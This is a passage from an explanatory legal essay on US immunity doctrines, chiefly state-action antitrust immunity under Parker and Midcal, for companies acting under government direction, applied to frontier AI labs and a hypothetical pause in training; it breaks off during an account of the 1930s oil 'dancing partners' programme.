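# Legal immunity for companies acting under government direction

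## What it means to act under government direction, and what a company can be sued for

American law sometimes gives a company immunity from lawsuits or prosecution for doing what officials wanted. As of December 2026, no single rule decides when. Judges created some of the protections and Congress wrote others, and each has its own conditions, so a company can qualify for one but not another on the same facts. One covers companies that carry out a US state's policy. Another covers contractors that do what the federal government validly authorised. A third covers companies that obey orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President steer industrial output for national defence.

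The older cases concern river works, military helicopters, petrol and telephone records. In 2026 the subject became relevant to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems ("frontier models"), because the federal government began to influence which customers they could serve and when.

### From silence to statute

"Direction" can mean anything from an Act of Congress to an official's failure to object. These forms differ mainly in what happens to a company that declines.

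The weakest case is *silence*, where officials know what a company is doing and leave it alone. Earlier in 2026 the lab Anthropic showed Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to an exclusive group of users, as Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. That was Anthropic's own choice, and it would have remained so even if officials had quietly approved.

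*Encouragement* is a public statement that the government would like something. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(b) told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab that joined the framework would struggle to use the order itself as a defense against a lawsuit.

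The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read the order as encouraging early access without requiring it, but asked whether officials might use the review period to extract concessions, or "soft mandates". An earlier draft had a 90-day window, and the White House cancelled its signing about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warned that without an order, access would continue through back channels on terms set case by case. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. A defendant would struggle to prove what an unpublished framework encouraged.

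An *informal request* goes to a particular company about a particular act. On June 26, 2026, the lab OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI attributed the limit to a government request and objected to such a process becoming the default. Accounts differ on whether officials could veto partners or were only told whom OpenAI had chosen, a difference that matters to a customer left off the list. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that officials had approved each of about 20 names. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relayed a report that chief executive Sam Altman told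 staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began on July 9, after the administration approved it.

A *contract term* binds a company that has agreed to it. The Commerce Department signed agreements with frontier labs for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test their models before release. A lab can decline to sign, though declining may have consequences. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it.

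A *binding order* carries legal penalties. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to supply the models anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls lasted 18 days.

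The letter restricted access for foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but Anthropic went further. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. An American customer with an all-American staff would have lost service that night, even though no official had ordered Anthropic to cut that customer off. The extra step could be seen as part of obeying the order or as a business decision about how to obey it. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the first view if it could not sort users by nationality overnight. But many claims of protection are harder to defend when a company's response differs from what the order requires.

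A *statute* is the strongest form of government direction, because Congress commands or permits the conduct. Neither June episode rested on a statute written for AI models. In its statement, Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it wanted a transparent statutory process for doing so.

In practice the categories overlap. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause its release, an administration official told Axios, and the export letter followed when persuasion failed. OpenAI received its request while Anthropic was still under those controls. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but its executives had just seen what could happen to a company that did. Several of the protections require a legal command or a valid authorisation, and a well-founded fear of a future command does not meet that requirement.

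### Six things people call "immunity"

A company that asks officials for "immunity" might receive any of six things, and some are worth far less than others.

1. *Immunity from suit* is a right not to be tried at all, usually enforceable by an immediate appeal. A police officer who claims qualified immunity, for example, can often appeal a judge's refusal before any trial.
2. *A defence to liability* is a ground for winning a case, which the defendant may have to litigate to final judgment. A seller that stopped shipping because of an embargo may well prevail, after two years of document requests and a trial.
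3. *Preemption* is the displacement of state law by conflicting federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules that gave carmakers a choice of safety restraints defeated a state-law claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag.
4. *An exemption* takes conduct outside a statute altogether. Workers who form a union to bargain over wages do not thereby violate antitrust law, because Congress exempted them.
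5. *Indemnity* is a promise by the government to pay what the company has to pay. A contractor with an indemnity can still lose a $50 million verdict in open court, and then send the government the bill.
6. *A prosecutor's decision not to act* is a choice by one office about its own cases. The Justice Department may tell two firms that it has no present plan to challenge their joint project, and a competitor may sue them the next morning.

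Immunity differs from a defence mostly in how much time and money it saves a lab. A lab with a good defence but no immunity still has to hand over internal emails and prepare for trial, and may settle a case it would have won.

### Four acts against a rival

Now consider a fictional lab, Alder, and its rival, Birch. Federal officials decide that they want Birch slowed down and Alder's capacity at the government's disposal. At their behest Alder does four things:

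1. It refuses Birch access to its models, or to chips it controls.
2. It agrees with other labs to stop training new models.
3. It breaks its contracts with Birch in order to serve the government first.
4. It disrupts Birch's computer systems.

In the June episodes, OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted access to their own products, and neither acted against a competitor. The episodes are examples of government direction, but we can learn little from them about the liability Alder would face.

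Acts 1 and 2 are mainly antitrust problems. The central federal antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it takes at least two parties to violate it. Section 2 bans monopolising a market, attempting to, or conspiring to, and a single firm can violate it alone. Being large is legal under section 2, because the offence requires both monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it, and conduct that excludes rivals by means other than a better product.

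**Act 1** is therefore less risky than it looks, provided Alder acts alone. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that even a monopolist may generally choose whom it deals with. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a dominant ski resort ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller neighbour, giving up short-term revenue to hurt it. Birch would cite that case if Alder had been selling to it at a profit and abruptly stopped. Birch's position would be much stronger if Alder and other labs *agreed* to refuse it, because that is a group boycott and section 1 applies. Separate compliance with the same official request isn't an agreement among the labs, but a call between them to settle the details could be evidence of one.

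**Act 2** is an agreement on its face. Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, so defendants cannot defend them by showing good effects. Other agreements go through the "rule of reason", which weighs in detail their harm and benefit to competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warned that even a coordinated delay in *releasing* models could resemble an output restraint, and potentially a per se violation. It also argued that public-safety justifications do badly under the rule of reason. Its writers helped develop a bill to protect such coordination, so they have some interest in the legal risk looking high. But the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) supports their point about safety. The Court rejected an argument that a ban on competitive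 bidding was reasonable because it kept buildings safe. A court might decline to apply the per se rule to a halt in training, which is a less familiar restraint than a price-fixing cartel. Alder would still have to defend the halt by its effect on competition, even though the real reason for it was safety or national security.

Birch may not be the one to sue over act 2, because it gains if its competitors stop improving their products. The injured parties are customers who pay more or get worse models, and there has already been a class action over an AI slowdown.

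**Act 3** is a matter of state contract law. Birch can claim the profit it would have made had Alder performed, and might ask a judge to order performance. Whether Alder acted from malice or patriotism is usually irrelevant. A contract clause excusing delays caused by government action could help Alder, as could a legal order that made performance impossible. If Alder persuades a cloud provider to break its own contract with Birch, Birch can add a tort claim (a civil claim for a wrong other than breach of contract) for interference.

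**Act 4** is the most serious. Intentionally damaging someone else's computers without authorisation is a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also lets victims sue in many cases. State law adds further crimes and torts. Section 4 of the executive order that invited labs to cooperate with the government also directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers.

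### Who can sue, and for how much

Antitrust claims are expensive because of a multiplier. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets a person injured in their business or property by an antitrust violation recover *treble damages*, three times the proven loss, plus legal fees. Suppose Alder and two other labs jointly cut Birch off from chips, and Birch proves that it lost $200 million in profit:

$$3 \times \$200\text{ million} = \$600\text{ million}$$

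Birch can collect the whole $600 million from Alder alone. Each conspirator owes the full amount, and under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) Alder has no federal right to make the others contribute. If one of them had already settled for $50 million, the court would subtract that sum after tripling the damages, leaving Alder liable for $550 million. A contract claim for the same loss would yield $200 million.

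Besides private plaintiffs, state attorneys general can sue for treble damages on behalf of their residents and can enforce their own states' antitrust statutes. Many of those statutes allow claims by indirect purchasers, such as people who bought an app built on Alder's model, whom federal law mostly bars from damages. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil cases. All of these plaintiffs can seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. An injunction may hurt a lab in a race more than damages would.

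Sherman Act violations can also be felonies, with fines of up to $100 million for a company, or more if the gain or loss is large enough, and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors have mostly kept those charges for deliberate cartels, so they would be unlikely to bring them over an openly announced training halt. Companies must also comply with foreign law. A letter from the US government does not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking EU competition rules.

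### Why one agency's promise is not enough

Suppose a Justice Department official assures Alder that the department won't sue over act 2. Birch and Alder's customers could still sue, because Congress gave them claims of their own, which the official has no power to waive. The states could also sue, since they are separate governments with separate laws. In 1988 the FTC settled its objections to a merger of two supermarket chains, and California sued the next day. In *California v. American Stores* (1990) the Supreme Court held that the state could seek to have the merged company broken up, despite the FTC's approval.

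Official reassurance has proved insufficient before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Just Security notes that enough doubt remained for Congress to pass a statute the following year. Agencies can also withdraw their guidance, as the same two did in late 2024 with their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

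A company also cannot easily hold the federal government to an official's assurance. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers bought federal insurance after a local agent assured them that their reseeded wheat qualified. The regulations excluded it, and drought destroyed the crop. The Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to pay, because the farmers should have checked whether the agent had authority to make the promise.

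Written relief from government restrictions may be temporary, even when it comes from an official with the authority to grant it. Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, after the company agreed to address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right, in his letter, to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments.

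## State-action immunity: when a US state's policy displaces federal antitrust law

A US state can give companies stronger protection than a federal official's assurance can. If a company carries out the state's own policy under the state's control, federal antitrust law does not apply to that conduct. Competitors and customers cannot recover treble damages under federal antitrust law, and the Justice Department and the FTC cannot enforce it against the company for that conduct. Judges created this rule for states and, in the words of *ICANN and Antitrust*, "those they deputize". No equivalent rule exists for federal officials, so a company would not gain this immunity by acting at their request.

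### The raisin programme

In 1940 one district of California produced almost all the raisins Americans ate and nearly half the world's crop. State law let the district's growers limit competition among themselves, with official approval. Ten growers could petition a state commission, most of whose members the governor appointed. If the commission agreed after a public hearing, a committee chosen from the growers' nominees wrote a marketing plan, which the commission could change. The plan took effect once 65% of the growers, owning 51% of the acreage, consented. It then bound everyone, and selling outside it was a crime.

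Under the 1940 plan, a grower with 100 tons of good raisins could sell only 30 tons through ordinary channels, after paying $2.50 a ton for a certificate. Another 50 tons went into a pool that the committee sold gradually to steady the market. The last 20 tons went into a surplus pool for by-products and similar uses. The price to growers rose from $45 a ton before the plan to $55 or more immediately afterwards. Brown, a grower and packer who had already contracted to sell 762.5 tons, sued the officials in charge.

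In *Parker v. Brown* (1943) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the plan. It assumed that the growers would have violated the Sherman Act if they had made the same arrangement privately, but California had adopted the plan and enforced it with criminal penalties. The Court found nothing in the Act's text or history about restraining states, and the Act's sponsor had described its target as "business combinations". Under the Constitution, states are sovereign except where Congress limits them, and the Court would not infer a limit from the Act's silence. The growers' vote did not make the plan a private agreement, because California had made the vote a condition of its own regulation.

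The Court added that a state cannot protect people who violate the Sherman Act simply "by authorizing them to violate it". California could therefore run a raisin cartel, but it could not merely pass a law declaring raisin cartels legal. Most later disputes fall between these two cases.

### The Midcal test

California also required wine producers and wholesalers to file price schedules, and it punished wholesalers who charged less. In 1978 the state accused a distributor, Midcal Aluminum, of selling 27 cases of wine below the price set by the Gallo winery. Midcal replied that the pricing law itself conflicted with the Sherman Act, and won. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), the Supreme Court drew two requirements from its earlier cases:

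1. *Clear articulation:* the state must have clearly expressed the restraint on competition as its own policy.
2. *Active supervision:* the state must itself supervise how private parties carry that policy out.

California's wine law met the clear-articulation requirement, since it was plainly meant to let producers control resale prices. But it failed the active-supervision requirement because officials enforced whatever prices the producers chose, without setting them, reviewing whether they were reasonable or monitoring the market. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing. If Alder and its fellow labs filed a pause agreement with a state agency that merely enforced it, they would be in much the same position as the wine producers.

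### Clear articulation

A state can shield anticompetitive conduct from federal antitrust law without compelling it. *Goldfarb* (1975), a case about lawyers' minimum fees, had seemed to require compulsion, because the Court wrote that it was not enough for a state to prompt an anticompetitive act. In *Southern Motor Carriers* (1985), the Court held that permission was enough if the state clearly intended to replace competition with regulation. Trucking companies in four southeastern states had met in "rate bureaus" to agree on the prices they would propose to state regulators. The states allowed joint proposals, but any company could file its own. The Court saw little sense in a rule that would push states into making joint pricing compulsory.

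Alder would therefore not need a state order to join a pause, but it would need a law that contemplated the pause. *Southern Motor Carriers* allows courts to accept a law that is not very specific. Mississippi, one of the four states, did not mention joint pricing in its statute. The statute only told a commission to set "just and reasonable" rates, which was enough to show that the legislature did not want the market to set them.

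The Court became stricter in *F.T.C. v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc.* (2013). Georgia law listed 27 powers of local hospital authorities, including the power to buy and lease hospitals. The authority in Albany, Georgia, owned one of the two hospitals in its county, and a private company ran it. The authority agreed to buy the other hospital with money the company controlled, and to lease it to the company's subsidiary for $1 a year. Together the two hospitals had 86% of the local market. A federal appeals court held that the deal was immune, reasoning that legislators could have anticipated that a power to buy hospitals would lead to some anticompetitive purchases.

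All nine justices disagreed and held that a loss of competition is "foreseeable" only when it is the inherent, logical or ordinary result of the power the state granted. Hospitals and companies routinely buy property without creating monopolies, so a general power to buy property does not show a policy in favour of monopoly. The Court added that it disfavours state-action immunity, which suggests that a lab should not expect to win on an ambiguous statute.

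### Supervision that actually happens

Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership at the local clinic and set up a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic then used the town hospital's peer-review process to try to end his right to work there. He sued and won an antitrust verdict of $650,000 before trebling. The doctors claimed immunity because Oregon required hospitals to conduct peer review. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled against them because immunity requires state officials to have and use the power to overturn a hospital's decision on the merits, and no Oregon official had that power.

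Four states had the power to reject the fees that title insurers fixed jointly through rating bureaus. The bureaus filed their rates with the state, and the rates took effect unless officials rejected them within a set time. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court looked at what officials had done with the filings. At most, they had checked the arithmetic. In Wisconsin, a bureau took seven years to supply information that officials had requested, and its rates stayed in force throughout. The Court denied immunity in Wisconsin and Montana and sent the other two states' cases back for further review. A later appeals decision, *Ticor Title Ins. Co.*, quoted the central rule that the "mere potential for state supervision" is no substitute for a decision by the state.

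Thirty-six states had asked the Court not to find immunity easily. If ordinary regulation created immunity, a state that only wanted to monitor an industry could unintentionally legalise its cartels.

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned regulators who were themselves competitors. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. After dentists complained about cheap teeth-whitening in shopping malls, the board sent at least 47 letters telling the providers to stop. North Carolina had created the board by statute, but the Court held that a board controlled by active participants in the market needs the same supervision as a private group to claim immunity. The supervisor must review the substance of each decision, have the power to veto or modify it, and not be an active market participant.

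*Antitrust Immunity* (2020) described the dental decision as "potentially revolutionary", since many licensing boards have a similar make-up. Two years after the ruling, Myers, in *Litigation, Legislation and Policy*, was still tracking its consequences for the national association of state attorneys general. The law firm Carlton Fields noted that the Court had narrowed the immunity in both the Georgia hospital case and the dental case, while claiming to leave it ample room. A state AI board with a majority of lab employees would face the same problem as the dental board. States would be strongly tempted to create one, because expertise in frontier models is concentrated in the companies they would supervise.

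### Alleged conspiracies with officials

Birch might argue that Alder had corrupted the process by lobbying for a law that suited it. That argument failed at the Supreme Court in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991). One company controlled more than 95% of the billboards in Columbia, South Carolina, and its owners were friends with city politicians. When a competitor, Omni, began putting up signs, the city restricted new billboards. Omni had persuaded a jury that the city and the incumbent conspired, but the Supreme Court ruled that such a conspiracy would not remove the immunity.

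The Supreme Court threw out the verdict and refused to recognise a "conspiracy exception" for agreements with officials. Officials often do what private groups urge, so such an exception would leave little of the immunity. The Court also declined to make judges decide whether officials had acted in the public interest or for selfish reasons. It left open a possible exception for a government that participates in the market as a buyer or seller. If a state bought large amounts of computing power from Alder, Birch might have an argument for that exception.

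*Omni* protects a restriction that the government imposes, but not an agreement among private firms that no official reviews. Alder could lobby a governor for a pause statute without losing the immunity, but the pause would still have to pass the *Midcal* test.

### Immunity from suit, or only a defence?

Despite its name, state-action immunity often works as a defence to liability. The federal appeals courts for the Fourth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits do not let a defendant appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects the immunity. The Fifth Circuit allows an immediate appeal by public bodies but not by private companies, while the Eleventh has allowed one by a private utility. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. A lab there could win quickly if the trial judge accepted the immunity at the outset, but not if the judge wanted evidence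 about how closely the state had supervised a pause. That is a real risk, because active supervision depends heavily on facts.

### A working model: hospital mergers

States deliberately use this immunity when they issue *certificates of public advantage*, which let competing hospitals merge under state regulation. The legislature declares that it wants regulation to replace competition where a merger would do more good than harm. The hospitals apply, and a state agency weighs the likely savings and better care against the loss of competition. If the agency approves the merger, it attaches conditions, such as a limit on prices or profits. The hospitals report regularly, and the agency can enforce the conditions or revoke the certificate. *The COPA Problem* (Nickel, 2024) described this immunity as a significant obstacle for the FTC, which usually opposes mergers between the only hospitals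 in a town.

The evidence on prices is discouraging. FTC staff summarised studies of several such mergers in 2022:

- In Great Falls, Montana, the merged hospital raised prices by at least 20%, relative to comparable hospitals, after the state repealed its oversight law in 2007.
- In Asheville, North Carolina, prices at Mission Health rose by at least 20% more than at comparable hospitals *while* the certificate was in force, and by at least 38% after the state ended it.
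- In southern Maine, a hospital's prices rose sharply after its certificate expired, and quality fell.

These are only a handful of mergers, and no one can observe what the hospitals would have charged had they stayed separate. Still, the pattern makes sense. Supervision can hold prices down while it lasts, as it seems to have done in Montana, but lawmakers lose interest or the hospital lobbies to end it, and by then the competitor no longer exists.

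Problems can arise even while state oversight continues, as they did with Ballad Health. It formed in 2018 from the two main hospital systems in a region that straddles Tennessee and Virginia, and it needed separate approval from each state. Tennessee set a charity care target, then waived it for several years when Ballad fell short. A state agency can hardly threaten to close a region's only hospital system after allowing it to form.

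A training pause is easier to reverse than a merger. If the state withdrew its approval, Alder and the other labs would still be separate companies and could resume competing the next day. Customers would have missed out on some models, but they would not be left with a permanent monopoly. A supervisor could therefore threaten to end a pause more credibly than Tennessee could threaten to break up Ballad.

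### The proposal to let any state authorise cooperation

In September 2026 Feldman, Xiao and Dagher proposed using the same immunity for AI. The thesis of Just Security's *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (2026) is that a single state, without waiting for Congress, could authorise labs to cooperate on safety. For that to work, five things have to be true:

1. Antitrust law deters labs from safety cooperation that they would otherwise undertake.
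2. Federal antitrust law does not reach private conduct that passes the *Midcal* test.
3. A state can pass the test by permitting cooperation, without ordering it.
4. A state is able to supervise the cooperation.
5. One state's approval is enough, even though the labs, their data centres and their customers are spread across the country.

Premise 1 is plausible but hard to measure. Felstead (2025) listed the main antitrust concerns for cooperating labs as limits on output, division of markets and exchanges of information, and warned that fear of investigation might deter even beneficial projects. That fear has some basis. In September 2026, eight days before the proposal appeared, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, harming paying subscribers.

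Labs also have strong commercial reasons to keep training, and antitrust law is a convenient excuse for a company that does not want to stop. Those reasons also partly explain why permission to *agree* might matter. Lawfare cited an argument by Amanda Askell (a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic) and others that unsafe racing is a collective action problem, in which each lab might prefer that everyone slow down but expect to lose by slowing down alone. An enforceable agreement addresses that problem directly, and much better than separate promises do.

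*Parker*, *Midcal* and *Southern Motor Carriers* establish premises 2 and 3. The argument is most likely to fail at premises 4 and 5, especially for a step as drastic as act 2, Alder's agreement with other labs to stop training new models. Sharing the results of safety tests would be much easier to defend, because it restricts output less, if at all, and a state could review it without deciding how fast a whole industry should progress.

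### What a pause statute would need

Existing state laws would not protect act 2. The frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A duty to publish a safety plan does not ordinarily lead competitors to agree to stop making products. Under *Phoebe Putney*, a court would probably find that these laws articulate no policy of displacing competition in training models.

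A new statute would have to say explicitly that the legislature wants regulation to replace competition in the training of frontier models, and that developers may agree to suspend training on terms approved by a named official. The official should approve the agreement before the pause begins, in a written decision with reasons. An agreement should never take effect because the official failed to object in time, since that was how the title insurers' rates took effect in *Ticor*. The official would also need the power to rewrite or end the agreement.

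The immunity would cover only conduct within the approved policy. Suppose the statute covers a pause in training and Birch declines to join. Alder and its partners might be tempted to cut off Birch's chip supply, because they lose more from a pause if a competitor keeps training. A law permitting labs to stop their own training would not authorise them to boycott a lab that continued.

A state could avoid that problem by ordering every developer in its jurisdiction to stop. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that a city's rent controls amounted to price-fixing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a restraint that government imposes on its own does not become an agreement merely because competitors all obey it. Under a genuine order, Alder would need state-action immunity less, because it would not have agreed to anything. But a compulsory pause would raise much stronger constitutional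 objections than a voluntary one.

### Who could supervise a pause

Alder and two other labs might propose a six-month halt to training runs above 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier-AI law. The state official would have to decide whether six months was justified, whether several smaller runs counted as one large one, and whether the labs could keep improving their existing models. The state would need access to data-centre records to check that everyone had stopped. If a lab outside the agreement caught up after two months, the official might have to reconsider the halt. An annual review, which is common for hospitals, would come six months after the halt had ended.

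OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* questioned whether states can do such work, arguing that frontier testing requires expertise, resources and access that "no state can fully replicate", and that the federal government should lead it. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it would prefer one national regime to many state ones, but its factual point about states' capacity seems right.

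The legal test is less demanding than OpenAI's standard. No court has required regulators to match the expertise of the companies they regulate. California officials had to make real decisions about the substance of the raisin plan, but they didn't have to know more about growing raisins than Brown did. A state could use fees from the labs to hire technical staff, make audits a condition of approval and take advice from outside evaluators, as long as an independent official made the final decision. California or New York could probably manage this. In a small state with two analysts and a quarterly form to review, supervision would look much more like Wisconsin's oversight of title insurance.

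### Effects outside the state

*Parker* helps the proposal because it shows that effects in other states do not by themselves defeat state-action immunity. The Court allowed California's raisin programme even though between 90% and 95% of the state's raisins were sent elsewhere, so the programme raised prices for people who had no vote in California.

But the raisins in *Parker* grew in California and the packers had their plants there, while "any state" could include one with no frontier lab, no large data centre and few affected customers. *Parker* rests on a state's authority to govern, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether a state can immunise an agreement that companies make and carry out entirely elsewhere. The labs could create a connection by signing the agreement in the state, opening an office there and submitting to inspection. Some judges would accept that, but others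 would think the state was lending its authority to outside companies and would look for a way to reject the immunity. The claim is therefore much more likely to hold for California than for a state the labs had picked for its friendly legislature.

A national arrangement can fail to qualify for state-action immunity even when most states take part, if they do not supervise it. In the 1998 tobacco settlement, 46 states resolved their claims against the largest cigarette makers on terms that, according to a wholesaler's later lawsuit, helped those companies keep prices high and discourage competitors. In *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court refused to apply state-action immunity because the states did not supervise the companies' pricing. The manufacturers still won under a different doctrine, which protects petitions to government.

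Even with better supervision, state-action immunity would not protect the labs from other states' antitrust laws, because it is an interpretation of federal antitrust law. If Vermont authorised the pause, it could exempt the labs from its own antitrust statute but not from those of Texas or New York. Alder would need either a federal law that overrode the state statutes or approval from every state with a serious claim, much as Ballad needed approval from both Tennessee and Virginia.

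### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this a limit on state laws, called the *dormant Commerce Clause*, that applies even where Congress has passed no law. It is strictest on laws that favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. A neutral law can also be struck down if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. If a court invalidated the pause statute on this ground, Alder would lose the state policy that its antitrust immunity depended on.

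In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were outside California. The Court rejected a nearly automatic rule against state laws that change how companies operate in other states. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argued that AI is different because a farmer can build separate pens for Californian pork, but a lab cannot afford to train one frontier model for the Bay Area and another for everyone else. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued more broadly that many state AI bills impose large out-of-state costs that outweigh their local benefits.

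Those arguments apply mainly to laws that *require* something. A statute that lets willing labs pause doesn't compel out-of-state companies to do anything, and Birch can keep training. Customers elsewhere would still bear most of the burden. Those customers could argue that a small state had reduced the whole country's supply of new models for a safety benefit that its own residents would share only slightly. The state could respond that its residents are as exposed to a dangerous model as anyone else. It is hard to guess how a court would weigh a speculative catastrophe against a definite six-month delay, and *Ross* suggests that judges would rather avoid such comparisons.

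*Parker* rejected a Commerce Clause challenge to the raisin programme. One reason was that the US Supreme Court found it difficult to condemn a burden on interstate commerce that federal policy encouraged. The US Department of Agriculture had helped to design the 1940 plan, and a federal agency had lent money to support it. That reason would not carry over to AI, because the federal government has responded very differently to state AI laws.

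### Federal preemption

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company X.AI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. Two weeks later the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force joined the case against the state, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to suspend enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it entirely. Colorado legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. A state that authorised a pause against the administration's wishes could expect similar opposition, although the Justice Department would need a legal theory that fitted a voluntary scheme.

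Preempting a state law generally requires an Act of Congress or a valid federal rule made under one, so an administration's dislike of the law is not enough. In *Parker*, a federal statute allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to regulate raisin sales, and the Court assumed that a federal programme would have displaced California's. The state plan survived because the Secretary had not ordered a federal programme. Similarly, the mere possibility of federal rules on frontier training would not preempt a state's pause statute.

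Congress could change that whenever it had the votes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that one of Congress's main reasons for preempting state laws on new technologies has been to stop outlier states from imposing their preferences on the rest of the country. A pause approved by one state would be easy to oppose on those grounds. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite for heavy AI regulation among the new members elected in November but expected any bill to need the approval of a president who favours light regulation. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argued that unless Congress acts, states have an opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens. A federal exemption like the one Just Security discussed in August would avoid much of the uncertainty about state borders.

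Congress has withdrawn this sort of permission before. In 1975 it repealed a 1937 law that let states authorise manufacturers to fix resale prices. California kept its wine-pricing law and charged Midcal with violating it three years later. Any agreement Alder makes under a pause statute should end automatically if Congress preempts the statute. Otherwise, the other labs might hold Alder to a promise that had become a federal antitrust violation.

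## Antitrust law when the direction comes from federal officials

A company that follows a federal official's wishes cannot rely on state-action immunity, because *Parker* rests on respect for the states. Congress wrote the Sherman Act, and the executive branch has to obey it. If officials could excuse a company from the Act by asking for its help, they could suspend antitrust law through informal requests. Judge Randolph (1999), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Thomas v. Network Solutions, Inc.*, similarly reasoned that the state cases rest partly on federalism, which has no role when the regulator is federal.

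Federal direction can still protect a company, but courts require more than proof that officials wanted the conduct. The leading case is a criminal prosecution of oil companies.

### Gasoline and "dancing partners"

After the discovery of a huge oil field in East Texas in 1930, crude oil at one point sold for 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Small refiners had little storage, so they had to sell their surplus, known as "distress gasoline", at whatever price they could get. This "spot" market was small, but it affected prices across the Midwest because the big oil companies tied the price in most of their wholesale contracts to it.

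The National Industrial Recovery Act, which Congress passed in June 1933, let the President approve a "code of fair competition" for an industry and exempted conduct that complied with an approved code from antitrust law. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes became the oil administrator. According to TIME's *Oil's P. C. C*, President Roosevelt appointed a 15-member Planning and Coordination Committee, which would settle "the key question of price-fixing". One member was Charles Arnott, a vice-president of the oil company Socony-Vacuum. Ickes told the committee that fall, "Our task is to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis."

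In 1934 Ickes formally approved four programmes under which large companies could buy distress gasoline. The programmes had little success, and the Justice Department questioned their legality. That July a federal oil board asked Arnott to lead a voluntary campaign against price wars. Ickes followed with a letter "requesting and authorizing" him to form local committees that would "stabilize the price level". Arnott set up more than fifty state and local committees. The board worked closely with the committees, and Arnott reported to it on their progress in December.

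Early in 1935 a committee that Arnott had appointed designed a new buying programme. About 17 independent refiners in and around Oklahoma and Kansas were producing 600 to 700 tank cars of distress gasoline a month. Each large company chose at least one refiner as its "dancing partner" and took responsibility for buying that refiner's surplus. The term came from an executive who had compared the neglected refiners to wallflowers at a dance. The companies signed no contracts and set no penalties, but they bought 757 tank cars in the first month. Until June, the official code committee paid the expenses of the subcommittee that ran the programme.

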